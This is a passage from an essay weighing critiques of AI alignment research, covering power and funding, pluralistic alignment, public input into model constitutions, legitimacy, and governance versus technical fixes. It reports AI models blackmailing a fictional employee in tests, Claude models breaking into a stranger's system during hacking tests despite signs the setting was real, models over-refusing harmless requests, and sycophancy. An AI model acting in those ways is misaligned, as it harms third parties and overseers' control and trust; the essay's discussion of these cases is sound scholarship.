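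The two accusations also differ about motive. In the podcast discussion *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Torres said that profit explains perhaps half of what the leading AI companies do, and that their founders' beliefs explain much of the rest. If so, a company could be sincere about safety and still have a narrow idea of whose values matter.

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues trace such ideas to an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They studied its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. A student might join a reading group, find a job at an AI company through the same network, and then read safety research on the community's forums. Members now work in industry, universities and policy organisations,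 so their assumptions spread well beyond the group.

Funding helps determine who decides. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) puts AI safety research funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, at $336 million. In the podcast discussion, Ahmed described computer science professors who accepted grants from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund to free them from teaching, without looking into the ideology behind the money. Even a sympathetic account, Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, suggests that researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem may have lost some of academia's strengths as well as its drawbacks.

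A narrow community can still be right, and its critics belong to a community of their own. Ahmed's paper appeared with Gebru and Torres's in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*, whose contributors helped review each other's work. The editors told Hendrix that earlier reviewers had discouraged several contributors from writing about power. That may be a good reason for the arrangement, but AI safety researchers gave a similar reason for leaving the universities' journals.

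### Leaving the question open on purpose

Intent alignment researchers can answer that they never claimed to know whose values should prevail and that they leave that question to politics.

The philosopher Leonard Dung doubts that alignment researchers can keep values out of their findings. In *Values in science and AI alignment research*, Dung calls statements about alignment "mixed claims", meaning empirical claims in which at least one term contains a value judgement. Suppose users underrate how helpful long, demanding answers are. A model trained on their ratings would then be less helpful than its scores suggest, and a paper reporting that RLHF makes models helpful would be wrong, although its data were sound.

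Researchers could reply that their findings are conditional: if helpfulness means what raters reward, then this method produces it. Dung accepts that they could present their findings this way, but finds they mostly don't. In the empirical studies he discusses, no abstract labels any assumption as ethical or normative. He discusses only a handful, and says confirming the pattern would take a full review.

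The reply works for a researcher who states the condition, but it works less well for a company, which has to choose a goal before it can sell anything. That goal may be bad for everyone else. *Full-Stack Alignment* gives the example of a trading program that does what its owners want by exploiting gaps in financial regulations while keeping to the letter of them.

### Keeping the disagreement

Another reply is that developers can stop averaging. Work on pluralistic alignment tries to preserve disagreement, and Kazeev and Phan describe three versions that Sorensen and colleagues distinguished in 2024. With the question about hens, they would work roughly as follows:

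- **Overton pluralism** presents the range of reasonable answers, so the user sees both A and B.
- **Distributional pluralism** matches the spread of opinion in a population, so the model gives A 60% of the time and B 40%.
- **Steerable pluralism** lets the user or developer choose a perspective, and the model answers from it.

Each would treat the minority better than the model that answers A 98% of the time. But somebody still has to decide which answers are reasonable, which population to match, or how far a user may steer, so pluralistic methods make the choice less crude and easier to see without removing it. Distributional pluralism is also odd for users, because someone who asks once gets one answer more or less at random. A program that has to buy the eggs can't use the first method at all, because presenting both views doesn't complete the purchase.

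### Asking the public

If somebody has to choose a model's values, developers could ask the public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), presented at FAccT, describes the best-documented attempt, an experiment by Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. The experiment builds on Constitutional AI, a method that needs fewer human ratings because a model critiques and compares answers according to a written list of principles.

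The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography, and screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and statements they considered irrelevant, which left 275.

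To choose among these statements, Huang and colleagues used software to sort the participants into two groups of people with similar opinions. They then scored each statement by multiplying the estimated shares of the two groups that agreed with it. If 90% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller agreed, the statement would score 0.45, even though about three-quarters of all participants supported it. The researchers set the cut-off at 0.723 to get 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. A statement could not pass without the support of at least 72% of each group.

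They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half the concepts in the two documents overlapped. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on access for disabled people, and more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid. The model trained on it showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. The two models did about equally well on general knowledge (72.3% for the public's model and 72.4% for the other) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%), and raters found little difference in helpfulness or harmlessness.

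On political questions, however, the public's model gave answers two to three percentage points less representative of American opinion, across the political spectrum. The researchers think this is because the model declined to take sides more often. People who want an impartial assistant may not want one that repeats their opinions, so a model trained to copy the public's opinions could have gone against the public's wishes.

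The experiment shows that public consultation is practical and need not make a model worse, but it is weaker evidence that the public was in control. The researchers rewrote statements, merged similar ones and left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. They had no direct measure of how closely the model followed the principles, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far such models follow a specific principle. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The two-group formula moderates this, but a view shared by only a tenth of each group would still be excluded.

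Companies can also publish their principles without asking anyone first. Anthropic has its constitution and OpenAI has its Model Spec, a written description of how its models should behave. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that outsiders can understand and debate such a document much more easily than thousands of choices by anonymous raters. But outsiders can debate the document without having any power to change it.

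### Should AI follow people's preferences at all?

Kazeev and Phan argue that both RLHF and its pluralistic critics are wrong to start from people's preferences, which often lead to bad results even when nobody has distorted them. Raters reward agreement over correction, so models learn to flatter. Where bribery is common, a model adapted to local preferences would help users pay bribes.

Kazeev and Phan would instead train every model to be competent within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and respect for the rule of law. Pluralism would apply to matters such as language and manners, and to the many value trade-offs within those limits. Their model could write a persuasive sales pitch but would not invent a customer testimonial.

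This is persuasive about facts. If most raters underestimate how many of the world's children have been vaccinated, a model shouldn't be made to do the same. It helps less with the hens, where both answers may be accurate, honest and lawful. Lawfulness is also an awkward limit, since governments write the laws and some require models to endorse official claims. Kazeev and Phan reply that by lawfulness they mean predictable and impartial rules, not every statute, and that a model should stay silent rather than lie where the law allows silence.

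They defend their standards as what people, on reflection, want from AI. That sounds much like the rational and well-informed preferences on Gabriel's list, so they still appeal to human values. Somebody also has to decide which reflections count.

### Why good behaviour does not confer authority

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that even if a company chose well and its model behaved as nearly everyone would wish, people could still reasonably ask what gave the company the right to choose. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) uses "legitimacy" in a sociological sense, to mean a widespread belief, among the people subject to a power, that those who hold it exercise it rightfully. While alignment concerns whether a system pursues the right objectives, legitimacy concerns who may set them and whether the people who live under the system accept that authority.

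Abiri's main example is social media. Platforms gave far more people the chance to speak and organise, yet the public came to resent a few firms setting the rules. Meta responded with an Oversight Board that reviews its decisions and publishes reasons, rather like a court. Abiri thinks this can make moderation less arbitrary but doesn't justify Meta having such power over public speech. He expects the "constitutions" that AI companies write for their models to have the same weakness, because no political community wrote them.

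The example only partly supports Abiri's argument, because many people were angry at platforms for what they did, such as keeping users scrolling, as well as for who was in charge. A platform with better practices might have met less resistance. Legitimacy in Abiri's sense can also be undeserved, since people sometimes accept rulers who treat them badly, and a company could win acceptance through good advertising.

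His distinction does not depend on the example. Even if a tenant-screening program were accurate and fair, a rejected applicant could object that she cannot vote out or appeal to whoever approved its rules. Collective Constitutional AI would only partly meet that objection. Its participants could propose principles and vote on them, but no public had chosen these participants as its representatives, and a user who dislikes one of the 95 ideas has no way to contest it through the method.

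## Does the framing put a technical fix ahead of governance?

The third objection to the value alignment framing is that it draws money and attention towards fixing models and away from building institutions such as courts and regulators. Anyone who wants to contest a model's rules needs an institution that can hear the complaint and change the outcome.

Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson made a version of this case in "AI safety on whose terms?", their July 2023 editorial in *Science*. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar's lab summarises the editorial as an argument against a narrow technical approach, and for more research that places the risks of an AI system within the wider social systems it belongs to. Lazar made a similar argument when he opened a workshop at Stanford that November, saying that the best hope of setting goals such as "safety"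 was to combine deep technical work with an equally good understanding of incentives and power (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*).

It is hard to establish whether alignment research takes resources from governance. AlgorithmWatch points to OpenAI's grants for technical research on aligning superhuman systems, and to Britain's Alignment Project, backed by governments, companies, venture capitalists and philanthropists. It complains that superintelligence now ranks above democratic governance as the urgent question for humanity. But none of this shows that the money would otherwise have gone to regulators.

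Counts of published research don't show much crowding out either. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 papers from 12 conferences by keyword and found 2,874 that used only safety terms, 2,959 that used only ethics terms and 609 that used both. Most collaborations (83%) were within one field. However, just over half of the authors with two or more papers had used terms from both fields, so the fields are less separate than the collaboration figure alone would indicate.

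### The framing trap

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) describe five mistakes researchers make when they leave the social context out of a problem. One, the framing trap, is failing to model the whole system over which a social criterion such as fairness has to hold.

Suppose a program predicts reoffending with equal accuracy for black and white prisoners, but the parole board tends to follow its favourable scores for white prisoners and overrule them for black prisoners. The parole decisions are unfair even though the program passes a fairness test. An engineer who studies only the program will find nothing wrong, and could spend years improving its accuracy without correcting the problem.

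In *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?*, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024) argue that value alignment proposals such as RLHF neglect the part that democratic institutions play, through law and policy, in working out what a society values.

The trap is hard to avoid. The "whole system" around a parole decision could include the police, the courts and the housing market, and an engineer has to draw a boundary somewhere. Roel Dobbe, one of the paper's authors, comes from a field with some experience of deciding where to draw it.

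### Safety in use

System safety engineers hold that safety is a property of a whole system in use, including the people and rules around it, and that no design choice inside a model can guarantee it. For example, a nurse who asks a chatbot which common medicines are dangerous together can use the answer to protect patients, but somebody planning an overdose could use it too. Both may type the same words, so better training cannot fully solve the problem. A hospital could do more by limiting the model to staff who log in.

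At the Stanford workshop, Shalaleh Rismani presented a method from this field called System Theoretic Process Analysis. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent. They then map who or what controls each part of the system, look for unsafe control actions, and work out how those actions could lead to a loss. The list of losses limits how far the map extends, because analysts can leave out anything that has no bearing on a listed loss.

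The method assumes that the analysts already know which losses they care about and have some control over the system. The workshop's participants noted that this makes the method harder to apply to chatbots, since people can type anything into them and get almost anything back.

Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, calls the underlying difficulty the "curse of flexibility". Physical materials limit what a mechanical device can do, but software has few such limits, so its builders can give it far more functions than they can make safe. Leveson blames many serious accidents on software so complicated that nobody understood what it should do, or even what it should not do. General-purpose language models are an extreme case of this problem.

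### From "not sufficient" to "impossible"

Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues apply this to the usual aims of RLHF, which are to make a model helpful, harmless and honest. These aims often conflict. An overly cautious model may refuse to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which only means stopping a program. It may also refuse to tell a story about a trans person, which can itself be harmful because it implies that some people are unfit to mention. Helpfulness can conflict with honesty because raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. The paper cites an experiment in which models did much worse at simple arithmetic after a user asserted that 1 + 1 = 956446.

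Some of these are just mistakes. A more capable model correctly interprets the term "Linux process", and developers can train a model not to flatter people about their sums. The question about medicines supports the critics better, because even a perfect understanding of the words would not reveal who was asking.

In 2024 the researchers concluded that value alignment was "an impossible task, if seen from a purely technical point of view". They gave three main reasons:

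1. People's values differ, and societies keep renegotiating them.
2. No training data can cover every context in which values matter.
3. The aims conflict, and a general-purpose system has no clear boundaries within which developers could avoid the conflicts.

These are good reasons to think that technique is not enough, but they make alignment impossible only if it means behaving well by everybody's standards in every situation. Governance would be impossible by that definition too, since no parliament has ever satisfied everybody. Incomplete training data does not make alignment impossible either. No medical school can show its students every patient they will meet, but some doctors are still much better than others. If alignment means meeting a standard set by a legitimate process, engineers may well be able to achieve it, even though they cannot set the standard themselves.

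In the published version of the paper, *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025) are more careful, calling value alignment "misconceived" if people treat it as mostly technical. Their evidence supports this claim much better. They keep their most radical recommendation, to stop building very large general-purpose models and favour smaller ones with limited purposes. This would mean giving up a great deal, and a limited purpose doesn't guarantee a good result, as predictive policing software shows.

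### Predictive policing

Travis LaCroix uses this software as the main example for his account of alignment, which he takes from the economics of delegation. An employee may want different things from an employer, and the employer cannot watch everything the employee does. With AI there may also be many principals who disagree. LaCroix therefore describes three axes along which a system can be misaligned:

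- On the objectives axis, the goal written into the system differs from the goal people really have.
- On the information axis, people cannot see, understand or check what the system does.
- On the principals axis, the system serves some people at the expense of others.

Progress on one axis does not guarantee progress on another, and can even hinder it. For example, consulting more people may make the objective harder to write down.

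The stated aim of predictive policing is to reduce crime, but the software forecasts where crime will happen. Because nobody can observe all crime, developers train it on past arrests, which are a better measure of police activity than of crime.

Suppose two districts, North and South, have equal amounts of crime, but the police have always sent 60% of their patrols to North. If arrests follow patrols, 60% of arrests will be in North. A model trained on these arrests will recommend sending 60% of patrols there, and next year's arrests will seem to confirm the recommendation. The error will persist as long as the police follow the model, and it will grow if they move an extra 5% of all patrols to the top-ranked district each year. After four years, North will have 80% of the patrols, even though the two districts still have equal amounts of crime.

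That is a failure on the objectives axis, and it makes the failures on the other axes worse. The police cannot check the forecasts against crimes that nobody recorded. The residents of North have the most to lose from the model and the least opportunity to correct it. In practice, the police department, not the residents, becomes the principal.

LaCroix concludes that alignment is "fundamentally" a problem of governance, because any repair on any axis has to go through institutions. The example doesn't show this. Statisticians could adjust the arrest data for the number of patrols, or survey people about whether they have experienced crime. Somebody has to commission and pay for that work, so institutions matter here too. But a city council that held excellent public hearings and kept using unadjusted arrest data would get the same wrong map.

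Institutions also require engineers to calculate what load a bridge can bear, but this does not make the calculation fundamentally a matter of governance. LaCroix himself says that imperfect objectives and hidden information would remain even if people agreed on a fair procedure.

The problem on the principals axis, by contrast, would remain even if the map were accurate. The residents of North might still prefer better street lighting to more patrols, and no improvement to the map would settle whether they or the police should decide. That is a question of governance, and engineers who ignore it will not have aligned the system with the people who live under it. The example therefore shows that alignment is also a governance problem, which is enough to support the critics' claim that technical work is insufficient.

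LaCroix's scheme fits another problem less well. Alignment researchers worry that training may leave a model with motives that nobody intended, such as a readiness to blackmail people. LaCroix holds that artificial agents have no values of their own, and puts this worry on the information axis. But even if developers had complete information about a bad motive, the model would still have it, and removing it would still take engineering.

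### Is alignment something to finish?

The framing may also affect how soon companies release AI. Friederich and Dung (2026), in *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment*, compare much discussion of alignment to the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb. They say that people often assume one or more of the following about alignment:

- It is binary, so that a system is either aligned or not.
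- It is a natural kind, meaning a category that exists independently of human purposes, like gold.
- It is mainly a scientific and technical problem.
- It is realistically achievable.
- It is clear how to measure it.

Friederich and Dung argue that any of these may be false, and that the framing may lead a society to develop and deploy AI faster than is responsible. Politicians who expect scientists to solve alignment have less reason to pass laws in the meantime, and a company that believes its scientists have solved it has less reason to wait.

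Some researchers now talk as if alignment work were nearly done. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit an AI safety job because he saw "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, used to put the chance of human extinction from AI at 40–50% and now puts it at 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. This is some evidence that the attitude Friederich and Dung describe exists, but it doesn't show that the attitude has sped up any release.

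In his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, machine learning researcher David Krueger argues that nobody wants to deploy a badly aligned system, because it isn't useful. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful and profitable well before it becomes trustworthy. Krueger calls the stretch in between the "ditch of danger".

His example is a system that would earn its owner a billion dollars and has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. With about eight billion people alive, that is an expected 8,000 deaths, but the owner gets all the money and bears almost none of the risk. Partial success in alignment could therefore make deployment more dangerous unless somebody changes the incentives.

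The framing can also slow deployment. Someone who thinks alignment is either solved or unsolved, and that it is still unsolved, has a simple reason to forbid powerful systems altogether. Friederich and Dung's argument is about a tendency, and so far there is little evidence of how strong that tendency is.

LaCroix agrees with them that talk of "solving" alignment is a mistake. The forum post *Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* compares it to expecting a single paper on how to achieve permanent marital bliss. One reader replied that a system generally competent at managing such conditions would count as a solution. That seems right, but a solution of this kind can need continuing upkeep. Cities solved the problem of cholera in their drinking water by setting up waterworks and inspectors that they still have to pay for.

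### What governance cannot do alone

Defenders of alignment research can reply that no law can make a model follow rules that its developers do not know how to train into it. In Anthropic's tests, for example, models disobeyed their developers by blackmailing a fictional employee, and outlawing blackmail by chatbots would not make those models more obedient.

This is a strong reply to anybody who wants to replace technical work with regulation. But governments can also keep dangerous products off the market, as medicines regulators do with drugs they cannot make safe. A similar law for AI would not depend on the model behaving as intended. The regulator would still need tests to identify dangerous models, and only technical research can provide them.

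Another reply is that the critics define safety too narrowly. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose that AI safety include all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Work on bias, privacy and regulation would then already count as AI safety, and there would be no reason to rank it below work on alignment. They reject definitions that limit the field to future catastrophes. They also reject treating it as just a branch of safety engineering, which would exclude the philosophy of alignment and many proposals for regulation.

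This is a sensible definition of the field, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini admit that researchers often don't follow it. They also concede that questions about power and legitimacy don't fit naturally into the language of harm. For example, the tenant rejected by an accurate and fair program may have suffered no harm that a safety researcher would recognise.

Many technical researchers accept much of the criticism. Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, warn that too narrow a focus on value alignment may create "a false promise that a technological solution exists". Krueger, one of that paper's authors, says in his talk that alignment does not solve the problem of who holds power. If a superhuman system obeys its developer, one company may gain extreme power, and if every such system obeys its user, the result may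 be close to anarchy. He wants more technical work that supports governance, and says people in AI ethics have relevant expertise that his own community barely understands.

The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell went further at the Stanford workshop, using a standard argument for technical safety research to support the critics. Suppose a delivery company can divide its effort between speed, low prices and the safety of its riders, but the software that allocates this effort measures only speed and prices. Effort spent on safety improves neither measure, so the software will keep moving effort away from safety until none is left. Hadfield-Menell and Simon Zhuang proved more generally that, under fairly mild assumptions, optimizing an incomplete measure eventually makes outcomes arbitrarily bad by the true measure.

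Researchers usually read the proof as describing one person whose goals the machine has only partly captured. But the mathematics is the same if each goal belongs to a different person. The riders whom the company left out then end up worse off than if nobody had optimized anything. Valenzuela and Harding note that this conclusion may not hold if the goals are connected. For example, if injured riders deliver late, optimizing only for speed will also favor protecting them to some extent. The proof is a good reason to include the people affected, but it does not show that leaving them out always ends in disaster.

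### Two hypothetical cases

Suppose a company shelves a new model just before release because it falls short of the company's own standards in alignment tests.

In such a case, treating alignment as a technical standard would delay a release, because the tests would give the company a reason to hold back a product it had planned to sell. A regulator without such tests might not know that anything was wrong. The case would count against the view that alignment research only helps companies sell products.

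However, the company set the standard itself, and it could have set a lower one or decided that the launch mattered more. In this case, the company with the most to gain or lose answers LaCroix's question of whether a system is aligned enough, and for whom. Nelson's thick alignment would give the people affected a say in that answer. If an outside body could block a release, the decision would depend less on the company's goodwill, though that body would probably want to see the same test results.

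Suppose the safeguards fail while a company is testing how well its model can break into computers. The testers tell the model that it is in a simulation, but mistakenly leave it connected to the internet. Despite signs that its surroundings are real, the model breaks into a stranger's system. In its account of the break-ins by Claude models in the summer of 2026, Anthropic likewise blamed both its own security and the models' reasoning.

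A system safety engineer would start with the testers' failure to isolate the model properly, because proper isolation would have prevented the break-in however reckless the model was. An alignment researcher would start with the recklessness, because a model that took the evidence seriously could have stopped despite the testers' mistake. Both are right, and both repairs are needed, because testers will make more mistakes and a model that behaves well in one test may not do so in the next.

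Neither repair settles who should approve such tests, or who should investigate when they go wrong. A company that investigates itself may well publish findings that reflect badly on its model and precautions. But outsiders who doubt its account of the model's motives will need access to its records to check that account.
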